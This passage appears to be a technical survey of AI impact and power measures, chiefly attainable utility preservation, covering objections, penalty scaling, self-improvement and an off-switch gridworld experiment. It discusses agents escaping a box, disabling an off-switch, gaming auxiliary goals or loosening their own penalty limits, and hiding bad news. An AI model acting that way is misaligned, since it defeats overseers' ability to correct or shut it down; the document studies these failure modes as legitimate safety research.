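The three meanings differ when there has been a theft that the victim hasn't noticed. Suppose a traveller keeps the fare for Friday's ferry in a tin, and a thief empties it on Monday. If the traveller started asking friends at once, they would have a 0.6 chance of borrowing the fare in time. But they don't plan to open the tin until Friday morning, when it will be too late to borrow the money. On Monday evening, a neighbour who saw the thief comes round unexpectedly and tells the traveller.

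| | Optimal value | Bounded ability | Believed ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the theft | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After the theft, before the neighbour's visit | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| After the neighbour's visit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Impact of the theft** | −0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| **Impact of the visit** | 0 | +0.6 | −0.4 |

Believed ability matches what the traveller feels, since the traveller is cheerful until the neighbour arrives and upset afterwards. But it is badly wrong about who did harm, because by this measure the neighbour did harm and the thief did none. A machine that tried to avoid lowering people's believed ability would have a reason to hide bad news from them. Measured by optimal value, the theft does some harm, but less than it really did, and the neighbour's warning doesn't help. Bounded ability is the only one of the three measures by which the theft is a serious loss and the warning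 helps.

An agent's beliefs still affect its bounded ability, because they affect which plan it chooses. If the neighbour had been mistaken and the money were still in the tin, the traveller might have cancelled the trip without checking. The false report would then have prevented the crossing, just as a real theft would have.

Later work on measuring human power separates the two quantities. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), a robot calculates two numbers for each goal a person might have. The first is the person's own cautious estimate of how well each action would work, which the robot uses to predict what the person will do. The second is the robot's estimate of how often that behaviour would achieve the goal. Only the second is used to measure the person's power.

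They give the example of a robot that labels its buttons. Suppose a robot has two buttons, one for tea and one for coffee, with nothing to tell them apart. The model assumes that people expect the worst the robot might do within the promises it has made. An unlabelled robot has promised nothing, so neither button looks better than the other and the person presses one at random. The chance of getting the intended drink is 0.5 for either goal. Heitzig and Potham square these chances, add them and take a logarithm to base 2, which gives

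$$\log_2(0.5^2+0.5^2)=-1\ \text{bit}$$

If the robot labels the buttons and the person always follows the labels, both chances rise to 1 and the person's power rises to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. As with the code on the wall, the best plan for each drink worked just as well before the robot added the labels. Heitzig and Potham assume that people are this pessimistic about robots because the assumption gives the robot a reason to make its behaviour predictable, but they don't claim that people really are.

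A machine that measures impact has to rely on its own beliefs too, since it rarely sees the whole state of the world. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore uses a belief-based extension of attainable utility preservation (AUP) as one of five separately scored objectives for agents in partly observed environments. Using beliefs to estimate impact is different from defining impact as a change in belief, just as a doctor uses beliefs to estimate a patient's health without the health itself depending on them.

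### An agent that foresees everything

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, showed that the belief-based reading causes trouble when the agent is very capable. Turner had suggested that a designer might stop a superintelligent agent from seeking power by penalising it for becoming more able to achieve its own goal. Shah's objection runs as follows:

1. An event has an impact on an agent only if it changes the agent's belief about how much reward it can get.
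2. That belief changes only when something happens that the agent did not perfectly predict.
3. In a deterministic world each action has exactly one result, so an agent with perfect beliefs predicts everything that will happen as it carries out its best plan.
4. Nothing that happens along the way therefore has any impact on it.

If the argument is sound, the penalty is always zero, no matter how much money or control the agent acquires. Shah added that nobody will build a perfectly optimal agent, so the argument concerns a limiting case.

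The first premise carries most of the weight, as the corridor of four rooms shows. When a robot whose goal is room D steps there from room C, its optimal value rises from 9 to 10. Simple subtraction gives an impact of +1, even though the robot knew exactly what would happen. But in the notes to *The Gears of Impact*, TurnTrout matches felt impact to a different quantity, the temporal-difference error. This is the gap between what an agent predicted and what it now expects, allowing for any reward it has just received and for the time that has passed:

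$$\delta=R+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

For the robot's step into D, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0. The value rose from 9 to 10 only because the reward was one turn closer. In a deterministic world, an agent that knows its optimal values and follows the best plan always gets an error of zero, because the equation that defines optimal value makes the terms cancel.

The result changes if we track a goal that the robot isn't pursuing. The robot's optimal value for being in room A is 8.1 from C and 7.29 from D, so the same step gives an error of 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1, or about −1.54. The error arises even though the robot foresaw the step, because it was not following the best plan for A. Shah made this point in AUP's favour. Because AUP scores auxiliary goals against doing nothing, it penalises a robot for locking a door even if the robot always knew that it would. The perfect-foresight argument is therefore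 a much stronger objection to a penalty based on the agent's own goal than to AUP as Turner and colleagues tested it. Shah, however, warned that an agent might find ways to game the auxiliary goals.

Turner replied that the proposal was to penalise gains in power in the intuitive sense, not the formal one. Intuitively, power concerns the opportunities in a situation that an intelligence of roughly human level could easily notice and exploit. An agent that comes into a fortune gains this kind of power even if it fully expected the money. Turner admitted that the idea has some strange edge cases.

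Shah still objected that if a solution may appeal to human intuitions, then "be nice" and "do what I mean" are solutions too, and all of them require the AI to know something about humans. Turner answered that it is still useful to ask whether a robust penalty on intuitive gains in power would solve the problem, especially since researchers can formalise many intuitions about power. Shah replied that one could ask the same about niceness. Power was supposed to have the advantage that researchers might define it without mentioning humans, but such a definition would face the original objection. After a private discussion, Turner clarified that the claim was a narrow one about the concept, and that it should only slightly raise confidence that an implementation would work on a superintelligent agent.

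Shah's dilemma is not quite complete, because a definition can refer to a limited planner without referring to humans. For example, it could specify a program that gets 60 attempts at any code and sees only what the agent has observed. Suppose an agent foresees on Monday that it will read the code to a safe on Tuesday. Its beliefs don't change on Tuesday, but the program, if put in the agent's place for an hour on each day, would almost certainly fail to open the safe on Monday and succeed on Tuesday. This definition therefore counts reading the code as a gain, without using a model of a human. However, someone has to choose the program, and one that plans very differently from people will find different opportunities from the ones people mean by power.

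After the talk, Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, asked Turner a related question about an agent locked in a box. If the agent can already think of a good plan for escaping, doesn't it now have the power it would seem to gain by getting out?

If power is defined by optimal value, an agent in a box it can escape already has most of the power it would have outside. If being outside is worth 10 and escape takes three turns, then with a discount factor of 0.9 being inside is worth 7.29, and leaving the box recovers only the 2.71 lost to the delay. Turner called this the big issue with defining power by optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs cannot expect its own estimate of its power to rise, because the estimate would already include any rise it expected. The estimate can rise only when something surprises the agent. For example, if the agent thinks escape is too hard and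 then someone lets it out, it will see itself as having gained a lot of power.

That answer describes the agent's view of its own power, but a guard needs to know when the agent becomes able to find an escape plan that works, because that is when it becomes dangerous. This may happen long before the agent leaves the box, and it may not surprise the agent. If power means what the agent can achieve with the best plan it can find, its power increases at that moment. An agent that can already work out how to escape therefore has most of the power it would have outside. An agent that would never work this out gains that power only when someone opens the door.

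A commenter on the talk described an agent taking its first step towards a button that would make it omnipotent. If the penalty depends on what a perfect maximiser could do from each position, the step makes little difference, because the maximiser would have walked to the button anyway. With a discount factor of 0.9, each step raises the value of the button by about 11 percent. The commenter proposed using the agent's forecast of its own behaviour instead. An agent that takes one step can expect to take the rest, so it would receive a large penalty for that first step. But if its ordinary task also lies in that direction, the agent might expect the penalty to stop it before it reached the button, and the first step would then look harmless.

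### Which plans an agent can find

A definition based on an agent's bounded ability requires some way to tell which plans the agent would find. Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, told Turner that the definition seemed to depend heavily on attainability. Pace did not know how to define which solutions a human can find. The same problem arises for AI systems, which may at some point realise that they could take much more control of the world. Pace saw no way to measure when such a plan becomes attainable.

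Turner suggested limiting the algorithm either by giving it only a certain amount of data or by stopping its search after a certain time, but said that neither was a clean answer. Both limits are easy to state for the safe, but the result depends heavily on where we set them. An agent that can try 60 codes has a 0.00006 chance of success, one that can try 500,000 has a 0.5 chance, and one that can try a million is certain to succeed. Bounded ability is therefore better understood as a curve of success against effort. An event can move part of this curve and leave the rest unchanged. For example, writing the code on the wall greatly improves the chances of an agent that can try 60 codes, but makes no difference to one that can try them all.

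Howard-Snyder proposed a test that doesn't require a list of findable plans. On her account, a person can do something if trying would significantly raise the chance that they do it. For example, the tennis player Pete Sampras could ace most opponents even though he sometimes failed when he tried. The test suits bounded ability well because an observer can count successes without knowing how the player plans each serve. But it works best for things people attempt often. Nobody can run repeated trials of a person facing a firing squad, or of an AI system's first attempt to take control of its surroundings.

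In November 2020 Turner built the limits of human planning into another proposal, a test of whether switching on an AI would leave people less able to achieve a range of goals. The test uses a function that takes any goal a person might have and returns the plan they would follow. Turner wrote that the analysis would be obviously flawed if it ignored human cognitive abilities, but also that nobody can work out the function. A commenter complained that the definition shifts much of the difficulty to this function. Turner told AXRP in 2021 that it is hard to quantify a human's action space, the set of things a person can do, and that Turner did not know how to deal with the difficulties.

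Heitzig and Potham fill the gap with an explicit model. In their 2025 paper, a person acts partly from habit and partly by weighing up the options, and a number β sets how reliably the weighing picks the better one. If one button is worth 1 to the person and the other is worth 0, the chance of pressing the right one is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+1}$$

This is 0.5 when β is 0 and about 0.88 when β is 2. If β is 2 and the person has no habits, labelling the tea and coffee buttons would raise the person's power to about 0.63 bits rather than 1 bit. In the 2026 version, Heitzig and Potham leave the details of the model open.

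There is now a usable answer to Pace, but it depends on how clever the model assumes people are. If the model overestimates them, it will include opportunities they would never find, and a machine relying on it may therefore explain nothing to them. If the model underestimates them, the machine may remove an option they were about to use.

### Systems with no place to put a goal

Turner's repair also assumes that an agent will accept whatever goal we give it. Daniel Filan, the researcher who hosts AXRP, questioned this after the 2020 talk. A learning algorithm takes a goal as input, because one can train it on any reward, but the trained system often doesn't. Filan's example was a neural network trained to play an Atari game. It may have a goal inside it, and changing some of its numbers might make it play differently, but it has no obvious place to insert a new goal.

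Turner agreed that this would be a serious concern for anyone trying to measure the power of a real system, but defended the repair as a conceptual tool. Turner argued that imagining a person's goals as separate from the rest of their mind helps explain what people mean when they call someone powerful, even if nobody can cleanly separate the two.

Training the network again with a different reward would not get around Filan's objection, because it would produce a different network. The result would show what the training method can do, not what the original network can do. A network that plays one game very well may be useless at every other game, even if the same training method could learn them all.

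We also can't assume that the reward used in training is the network's goal, as Turner warned in a 2022 essay. Suppose a robot receives reward each time it puts a piece of rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever processes led to that action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. The robot may come to pursue a clean floor, or follow a set of habits, without pursuing the reward itself. If someone disconnects the device that records the reward, the optimal value for reward falls to zero, but the robot can still clean the floor as well as before.

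Turner has since revised part of the argument. Turner now thinks it more likely than in 2022 that training could make a system seek reward for its own sake, because language models learn what reward is from text before this kind of training begins. Turner still holds that a reward function is not by definition a system's goal. Researchers have to study a system to find out which goal it has, if any.

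Language-model agents fit the repair better than the Atari network because they accept goals in words. A researcher can give the same model a hundred different instructions from the same starting point and average the results. That average measures how well the model does what someone asks, which may differ from how well it could pursue a goal of its own. A low average doesn't show whether the model was unable to do the tasks or was able to but didn't.

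## What happens to measured impact when an agent becomes more capable

Agents' abilities often change. People learn skills and buy tools, and developers replace AI models with better ones. A gain in capability is itself an impact, because it raises the agent's attainable utility (AU) for many goals. It also changes the baseline for measuring later events, which add to or subtract from the new AU.

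### The gain and the yardstick

Suppose the prospector who has only hand tools buys a drill. The chance of casting the bell rises from 0.3 to 0.8, so the purchase has an impact of +0.5. If an earthquake then destroys the deep vein, the chance falls back to 0.3, an impact of -0.5. Without the drill, the same earthquake would have had no impact.

A gain in capability can also change how much later events affect a goal, even if the gain itself has no measured impact on that goal. Suppose the neighbour who walks to market buys a boat while the bridge is still standing. They were already certain to get there, so the boat adds nothing to that goal, though it may help with others, such as fishing. But when the flood destroys the bridge, their loss is 0.1 instead of 1.

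The equation that compared two agents also works for one agent with and without a new ability. The ability changes an event's impact by the same amount that the event changes the value of having the ability. A tool that works as a backup reduces later losses. The boat is worth nothing for reaching the market while the bridge stands and 0.9 once the bridge has gone, so owning the boat makes the flood 0.9 less harmful. A tool that depends on something fragile creates a new possible loss. The drill is worth 0.5 before the earthquake and nothing afterwards, so owning it makes the earthquake 0.5 more harmful.

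If AU means optimal value, some gains in capability have neither effect. When a chess player improves, the legal moves stay the same, so the best possible plan from any position is worth what it was before, even though the player's bounded ability has risen. Turner's 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, which introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), lists a related gap among its flaws. Turner had informal reasons to expect AUP to penalise self-improvement heavily, but the set-up offered no formal way to treat it.

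### Why one goal never changes alone

Turner's main theoretical support for penalising such gains was a theorem that an agent cannot change its AU for its own goal without changing its AU for some other goal. In the model behind it, the agent chooses an action at each step and then receives an observation. A utility function gives a score between 0 and 1 to a history of actions and observations, and the score is 0 if the agent has been off throughout. The set *U* contains every such function that a computer program could calculate. If *u_A* is the agent's own utility function, then for any action *a*

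$$Q_{u_A}(a)\neq Q_{u_A}(\varnothing)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{some other } u\in U \text{ has } Q_u(a)\neq Q_u(\varnothing)$$

Here *Q* is the AU after the action, and ∅ again means doing nothing.

Turner's proof starts from the fact that the agent controls its later actions whatever it does now. An action can therefore raise its attainable utility (AU) only by making some high-scoring observation more likely. Other utility functions also give that observation a high score, so AU rises for at least one of them. The argument for a fall in AU is similar.

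A commenter found a gap in this argument. An action that makes a good observation more likely may also make a bad one more likely, so AU for the second function need not rise. The theorem still holds because *U* is large enough to contain a function that works. The commenter suggested one that scores 1 for every history beginning with the action and 0 for every history beginning with inaction. An even shorter proof halves every score in the agent's own utility function, which gives a different function in *U* whose AU changes by exactly half as much.

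The shorter proof also shows that the theorem guarantees little, because the "other goal" may be the agent's own goal with every score halved. AUP discourages a gain in power only if the gain substantially changes AU for goals that differ from the agent's own, and whether it does depends on how the world is arranged.

The theorem also requires all of *U*, but a designer can only use a short list. Suppose the robot in room C of the corridor has "be in A" as its only auxiliary goal. If it locks the door to D, it can never reach D again, but its AU for being in A doesn't change, so the penalty is zero.

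Experiments support this better than the theorem does. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) generated auxiliary goals by giving every state of a small grid world a random score. In one level, the quickest route to the goal pushes a crate permanently into a corner. Five of these random goals were enough to make the agent take another route. If the agent's abilities to achieve different goals rose and fell independently, they argue, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of goals before finding one that protected the crate.

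### Self-improvement

Turner conjectured that AUP would prevent an agent from improving itself without limit. An upgrade is useful to an agent only if it makes the agent more capable for at least one step of the period it is planning for. During that step, a general upgrade raises the agent's AU for a great many goals at once, so AUP should penalise it steeply. Turner therefore expected the agent to make only the small improvements that its task required.

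Suppose there are twenty auxiliary goals, each with an attainable utility of 0.5. A faster processor that raises every goal's attainable utility to 0.6 has an unscaled penalty of 2. A better grip for chair legs, which raises attainable utility to 0.6 only for the goal about chairs, has a penalty of 0.1. If the agent's task is to build chairs, it can take the grip and do without the processor.

Turner named some exceptions to this conjecture. An upgrade that worked only while the agent was pursuing its penalised objective might leave its AU for other goals unchanged. To catch such cases, Turner proposed a further check that would also penalise actions that do nothing for the agent's original goal. A weak agent may not understand how its abilities are connected, in which case it will underestimate an upgrade's effect on them. Turner therefore expected AUP to be harder to get right for less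 intelligent agents.

AUP compares acting with doing nothing, so it penalises only the gains that the agent causes. If engineers are going to install a faster processor overnight whatever the agent does, the upgrade carries no penalty. Likewise, if a company replaces a model with a stronger one and keeps the old penalty in place, the agent's attainable utility jumps without being penalised, and every later penalty depends on how the designer chose to scale it.

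### Measuring impact in paperclips

A raw change in AU is hard to interpret. If an action changes AU by 0.002, a designer can't tell whether that is a lot. In 2018 Turner's answer was to compare it with something harmless. The designer gives the agent a device that makes one paperclip on request, and the agent works out the penalty for using it. That penalty becomes the unit:

$$\text{scaled penalty}=\frac{\text{Penalty}(a)}{N\times\text{Penalty}(\text{make one paperclip})}$$

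*N* is the agent's budget, measured in paperclips. No outcome scores more than 1, and doing nothing scores at least 0 with no penalty, so the agent will never choose an action whose scaled penalty is above 1.

The agent recalculates the unit at every step because its abilities change. Suppose its AU for every goal equals the share of its energy that it has left, and it starts with 1,000 units of energy. If the device uses one unit of energy per paperclip, making a paperclip lowers AU by 0.001. With a budget of 100 paperclips, the agent can use 100 units of energy.

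If the agent instead has a million units of energy, one paperclip lowers its AU by only 0.000001. Had the designer fixed the impact unit at 0.001, the agent could now use 100,000 units of energy before reaching its limit, although nobody had decided to trust it with more. Recalculating the impact unit from the paperclip brings the allowance back to 100 units of energy, which in this simple case corrects exactly for the change in scale.

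An agent might try to loosen its limits by arranging for each paperclip it makes to reduce its attainable utility more, since a larger unit means smaller scaled penalties. Turner added a penalty of 1.01, just enough to rule an action out, to any action the agent expects to increase the unit. A designer could also have the agent find the smallest nonzero penalty among fifty similar actions, and use the smallest such figure it has ever calculated as the unit. Because this minimum can never rise, an agent that grew rich and later lost its wealth would keep the strict limits of its rich period, which errs on the side of caution.

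A commenter worried that the paperclip would make the agent too cautious to be useful. People might be comfortable with the paperclip device but slightly more likely to switch the agent off after any other action. Being switched off removes nearly all the agent's attainable utility, so even a small rise in that risk could outweigh many paperclips. The agent would then avoid almost every action. The commenter pointed out that a flat penalty of 1.01 on every action would meet nearly all of Turner's listed requirements for a good impact measure, which suggested that usefulness should be one of them.

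### The same budget in stronger hands

Turner checked the paperclip unit against an agent with a solar system's worth of computronium, which is matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Because the agent keeps recalculating the unit, Turner expected the penalties and the budget to stay roughly the same. But the agent might make several times as many paperclips, because it would know more efficient ways to use its budget. In the energy example, an agent that has learned to make a paperclip with a fifth of a unit of energy can make 500 paperclips from the same 100 units.

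More paperclips are harmless enough. The trouble is that greater efficiency applies to harmful plans too. Suppose the agent scores each plan by its utility minus its impact divided by *N*, with impact in paperclips:

| Plan | Utility | Impact for the weaker agent | Impact for the stronger agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful plan | 0.6 | 12 | 12 |
| Catastrophic plan | 0.9 | 120 | 24 |

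The helpful plan beats doing nothing once *N* is above 12 / 0.6 = 20. The catastrophic plan beats the helpful one once *N* is above the extra impact divided by the extra utility. For the weaker agent this is 108 / 0.3 = 360, so a budget of 100 is safe by a wide margin. The stronger agent can carry out the catastrophe with much less effect on its own AU, so the threshold drops to 12 / 0.3 = 40. With the same budget of 100, it chooses the catastrophe.

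Turner recommended starting with a tiny budget, raising it slowly, and stopping as soon as the agent does something useful. Turner also worked out conditions under which this is safe, which require every catastrophe to have far more impact than any reasonable plan. The example meets these conditions at first but later fails them, even though the budget and the unit don't change. A budget that is safe for the agent's present abilities may not be safe after an upgrade, so the designer would have to start again each time. The conditions also concern impact on the agent's own attainable utility, which may leave out harm to people.

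### An agent that can do anything

Turner's other test was whether an impact measure would still work if an AI suddenly gained perfect control over every particle in the universe. Turner took perfect control to mean that the AI could switch between any two arrangements of the universe and remain omnipotent.

An omnipotent agent can undo whatever it does, so none of its actions changes its attainable utility for any goal. Making one paperclip and turning the Earth into paperclips both have a penalty of zero. The unit that the formula divides by is also zero, so Turner added a rule that in this case every action except doing nothing receives a penalty of 1.01. The agent could arrange the universe to score a perfect 1, but the penalty would reduce that to −0.01, so it does nothing.

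AUP passes the test only because of the special rule, since the impact calculation itself gives the agent no reason to hold back. Turner acknowledged that the result was trivial and unrepresentative. The rule also stops an agent that is certain to be shut down soon whatever it does, because its actions cannot affect what it could achieve afterwards. The rule sensibly treats total power and total helplessness alike, as signs that the impact measure has stopped working.

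An agent slightly short of omnipotence is a harder case, because its unit is small but not zero, so the rule never applies. Suppose it needs one turn to put anything back as it was. It then loses at most one turn on any goal, whether it has made one paperclip or covered a planet with them. Covering the planet may still carry a larger total penalty if it disturbs more of the auxiliary goals. But the size of the loss on each goal no longer distinguishes a paperclip from a catastrophe, as it does for an ordinary agent.

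*Towards a New Impact Measure* did not claim that AUP was already safe for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Turner thought there was good reason to hope it could become safe, partly because earlier problems had been easy to fix.

### Dividing by what the agent can already do

In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues allowed a designer to keep a mild reference action as the unit, but their experiments used a different denominator. They added up the differences between the agent's attainable utility (AU) for each auxiliary goal after acting and after doing nothing for a turn, then divided by its total AU after doing nothing. *Low impact agency* describes the result, which is in effect a percentage change, as a normalised distance.

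If the penalty is scaled by dividing the change in attainable utility (AU) by the agent's AU, the same change produces a smaller penalty as the agent becomes more capable. For an agent with an AU of 0.5, a change of 0.04 gives a penalty of 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08. For an agent with an AU of 0.9, the penalty is 0.04 / 0.9, or about 0.044, which is a little over half as large.

The effect is stronger for large gains, because AU on this scale cannot go above 1. An agent with an AU of 0.5 that made itself certain of success would have a scaled penalty of 1. At 0.9, the largest possible penalty for a gain is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, and at 0.99 it is about 0.01. So the agents most able to take complete control of the world would receive the smallest penalty for doing it.

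This denominator also depends on an arbitrary choice about scoring. Suppose a designer adds a constant bonus to an auxiliary goal, which the agent receives whatever happens, and this raises its AU for that goal from 0.5 to 1. The bonus doesn't change which plan is best, but it reduces the penalty for a change of 0.04 from 0.08 to 0.04. Turner and colleagues proved that this can't happen if the denominator is the penalty for a mild action, as in the paperclip design, because a constant bonus cancels out of any comparison between acting and waiting.

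### Dividing by the cost of waiting

In February 2020, while trying to extend AUP to superhuman agents, Turner argued that small changes near the top of the scale can matter more than large ones lower down. Turner suggested that going from an attainable utility of 0.5 to 0.9 is a far smaller gain in power than going from 0.9 to 0.99. An agent might reach 0.9 by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. The easy improvements would then be gone, so reaching 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people.

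Whether this is right depends on how resources turn into success. Suppose an agent with *x* units of resources succeeds with probability *x* / (*x* + 1). Going from 0.5 to 0.9 then takes 8 more units, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes another 90. But if each extra unit halves the chance of failure, the same two steps take about 2.3 and 3.3 units. It also depends on what causes the remaining failures. An agent that fails one time in ten because a tyre bursts can carry a spare, but one that fails as often because people switch it off can improve only by resisting them or winning their trust.

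The argument also creates a problem for defining impact as change in attainable utility (AU). Under that definition, going from 0.5 to 0.9 is more than four times as large an impact as going from 0.9 to 0.99, but Turner claims that the first change is a much smaller gain in power. If so, a difference in AU can't measure power by itself, at least for a single goal with a ceiling.

Turner held that boxing an AI, or confining it to an isolated computer, barely reduces a superintelligence's optimal attainable utility, and wondered whether anything short of shutdown would change it much. The claim is plausible if the agent is patient and can escape the box. With the discount factor γ of 0.996 that Turner and colleagues used in their experiments, being in a box that takes three turns to escape is worth about 98.8 percent as much as being outside, compared with 72.9 percent at a factor of 0.9. A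 box with no way out could remove nearly all of the agent's attainable utility.

Turner's new denominator was the cost of one step of inaction. The revised penalty is

$$\lambda\;\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s')\mid a]-\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s')\mid\varnothing],\;0\big)}{V_R^*(s)-Q_R^*(s,\varnothing)}$$

The top line is how much more able the agent will be next turn if it takes action *a* than if it waits. The bottom line is the value of the agent's best plan starting now minus the value of waiting a turn and then following the best plan. If waiting loses no value, the agent waits.

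The revision also measures the agent's ability to achieve its own goal *R*, rather than a set of auxiliary goals, because Turner thought a very capable agent might find ways to gain power that the auxiliary goals missed. It leaves out the reward the agent collects immediately, so that the agent isn't penalized just for earning reward. It counts only increases in AU because an agent that holds back from its best plan often lowers its own AU, and Turner did not want to discourage restraint. The formula compares acting with waiting, so an agent is penalized for its gains even if it foresees them.

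To see what the new denominator does, suppose an agent has an opening that will be gone in a turn, and that discounting is too slight to matter. Taking the opening earns nothing at once, but raises the agent's AU above what it would be after waiting:

| AU after waiting | AU after acting | Change divided by AU after waiting | Change divided by cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 1 |
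| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.044 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.994 | 0.004 | 1 |

In each row, the agent would lose by waiting exactly what it would gain by acting. An action that brought half the gain would score 0.5. The revised penalty therefore measures a gain as a share of the best gain available at that moment, and this share doesn't shrink as the agent approaches the ceiling. If the own goal of the agent in the box were the one measured, the penalty for each step towards the exit would be about 0.004λ under the old denominator and about 1.004λ under the new one, which is 250 times as much.

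The drawback is that a harmless step, when it is the best one available, incurs the same penalty as the best step towards escape. In the corridor, with γ at 0.9, each step the robot takes from room A towards its goal in room D incurs a penalty of about 1.11λ. The penalties for the whole walk total about 3.01λ after discounting, and reaching D is worth 7.29. So the robot walks straight to D if λ is below about 2.4, as it would with no penalty, and never leaves A if λ is above that.

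Victoria Krakovna, who had developed a related impact measure called relative reachability, raised this kind of objection in the comments. She expected a penalty based on the agent's own goal to make it either do nothing or maximise its reward, depending on how heavily the penalty was weighted. Turner accepted that critics had given good arguments against these particular equations, but still felt there might be a better way to express the idea behind them, which was to pursue a goal without becoming more able to pursue it.

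### The off-switch test

Turner tried the revised penalty on an off-switch problem from the 2019 experiments. An agent in a small grid earns one point for reaching a goal square. It shuts down after two turns unless it disables its off-switch, and it cannot reach the goal in that time. It can therefore earn the point only by disabling the switch, which the designers want it to leave alone.

| Version of the penalty | Weight λ | What the agent does |
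|---|---|---|
| 2019, looking one step ahead | 1 or less | Disables the switch |
| 2019, looking one step ahead | Above 1 | Leaves the switch alone |
| 2019, looking nine steps ahead | 0.67 | Leaves the switch alone |
| 2020 revision | 0.125 or less | Disables the switch |
| 2020 revision | Above 0.125 | Leaves the switch alone |

The one-step version fails at ordinary weights because it compares disabling the switch now with waiting a turn and then doing whatever is best. The agent can still disable the switch after waiting a turn, so the two options look nearly the same. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an auxiliary goal of staying switched on. If γ is 0.996, disabling the switch is worth 250 for that goal and waiting a turn is worth 249, so the unscaled penalty is 1. Comparing disabling the switch with an actual shutdown would have given a penalty of 250. The nine-step version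 passes because it follows both branches until the agent is running in one and off in the other.

The one-step agent's good behaviour when the penalty weight λ is above 1 is misleading. The agent leaves the off-switch alone because it has no incentive to reach the goal beyond it. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces the agent's attainable utility for every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty then equals the denominator that scales it, so the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative. The agent therefore won't reach the goal in any level, even one with no off-switch.

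With the 2020 revision, the agent resists correction only when λ is 0.125 or less. This low threshold is an improvement because a much lighter penalty is enough to keep the agent from disabling the switch. Turner also noted that the revised formula penalises the agent for following the best plan to the end of the level, but not for finishing it.

That explanation limits what the result can show. The penalty is about λ for each best step that earns no immediate reward. If a goal worth one point is nine moves away across an empty floor, the agent is penalized for the first eight moves, and the walk stops being worthwhile once λ is above roughly an eighth. So an agent could leave a switch alone at λ = 0.125 only because the penalty for walking that far outweighs the reward. In this level, an agent that never moves gets the best possible result. To show that the revised penalty specifically protects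 the off-switch, an experiment would need a level in which the agent can do something useful without touching it. Krakovna asked for tests in which an agent could do a modest task, do the task while taking over the world, or do nothing.

All these denominators share the weakness of depending on what the agent can do. Stuart Armstrong objected that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can change its measured attainable utility and so undermine the penalty. Turner largely agreed, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive to do this.

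In the 2022 thesis, Turner said the work did not include a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* uses AUP for only one of its five objectives, low impact, and has separate objectives for deference to people and access to the off-switch.

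## Comparing the size of an impact on two agents

The denominators above measure an agent against itself. People also want to compare agents, for example to find out whether a flood harmed one family more than another. The walker and the boat owner were easy to compare because they shared a goal. Comparing agents with different goals is much harder because the definition of attainable utility (AU) doesn't fix the size of a unit.

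### The missing common scale

A utility function describes what an agent prefers, including which gambles it would accept. If we multiply every score by the same positive number, or add the same constant to every score, the agent still makes exactly the same choices. So if *u* describes an agent's goal, this function describes it equally well:

$$u'=a\,u+b,\qquad a>0$$

Impact is a difference between two values of AU, so *b* cancels out and the new impact is *a* times the old one. Its sign stays the same, and so does the ratio between two impacts on the same agent with the same goal. If a flood reduced a farmer's AU by three times as much as a fire did, it did so on every scale. But a comparison between the farmer and a fisher involves two separate values of *a*, and their preferences don't determine how those values are related.

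Suppose agent A's attainable utility falls from 0.5 to 0.4 on a scale of 0 to 1, while agent B's falls from 50 to 45 on a scale of 0 to 100. In raw units, B's loss of 5 is fifty times A's loss of 0.1. But as a share of each agent's scale, A loses 10 percent and B loses 5 percent, so A's loss is twice as large.

Counting the money or goods each agent lost would give a common unit, but it wouldn't measure impact, because people differ in how well they convert goods into abilities. *Zero Sum Is a Misnomer* makes a similar point about games. In a theft, the thief gains exactly the goods the victim loses, but the victim may lose much more or much less utility than the thief gains.

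Some questions about two agents can be answered without putting their utilities on a common scale. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility* (2021) discusses the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement with the largest product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal. Multiplying one side's utilities by 100 makes every product 100 times as large, so the solution is still the same agreement. However, we can't use this rule to determine which side gained more.

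### Normalising by what an agent can attain

One remedy is to divide each agent's loss by the length of its scale, as in the comparison of 10 percent with 5 percent. This requires choosing where each scale ends, and that choice can make the result depend on the agents' capabilities again.

Suppose a weak agent's attainable utility (AU) is 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1, and an event lowers it to 0.05. The loss is half of what the agent could attain but only a twentieth of the full scale. The same event lowers a strong agent's AU from 1 to 0.9.

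| Agent | AU before | AU after | Loss as a share of the full scale | Loss as a share of what it could attain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.1 | 0.05 | 5% | 50% |
| Strong | 1 | 0.9 | 10% | 10% |

On the full scale, which measures how much less of the goal each agent can now achieve, the strong agent loses twice as much as the weak one. But the weak agent loses five times as large a share of what it could attain before the event. Both comparisons are correct because they measure different things.

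The second figure has the same drawback as the AUP penalty that divides by the agent's own AU. An official who compared such shares would conclude that the same loss harms people less as they become more able.

The full scale doesn't entirely avoid the problem either, because many goals have no natural maximum. For the merchants who want to ship as much grain as possible, we might set the top of the scale at the most anyone can ship, say 20 tonnes a day. A loss of 10 tonnes a day is then 50 percent of the scale. If a rival builds a railway that carries 200 tonnes a day, the same loss is only 5 percent of the scale, even if the merchants can't use the railway.

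### Averaging over a shared set of goals

POWER can avoid this problem by judging both agents on the same list of goals. We score how well each agent could do at every goal on the list, in the same way for both, and take the average, rather than asking how well a farmer can farm and a fisher can fish. Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, explains the idea by imagining an agent that doesn't yet know what its goal will be. Such an agent would do well to acquire money, friends and useful knowledge, because these help whether it ends up wanting to be a janitor or a president.

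In a Markov decision process (MDP), the formula is

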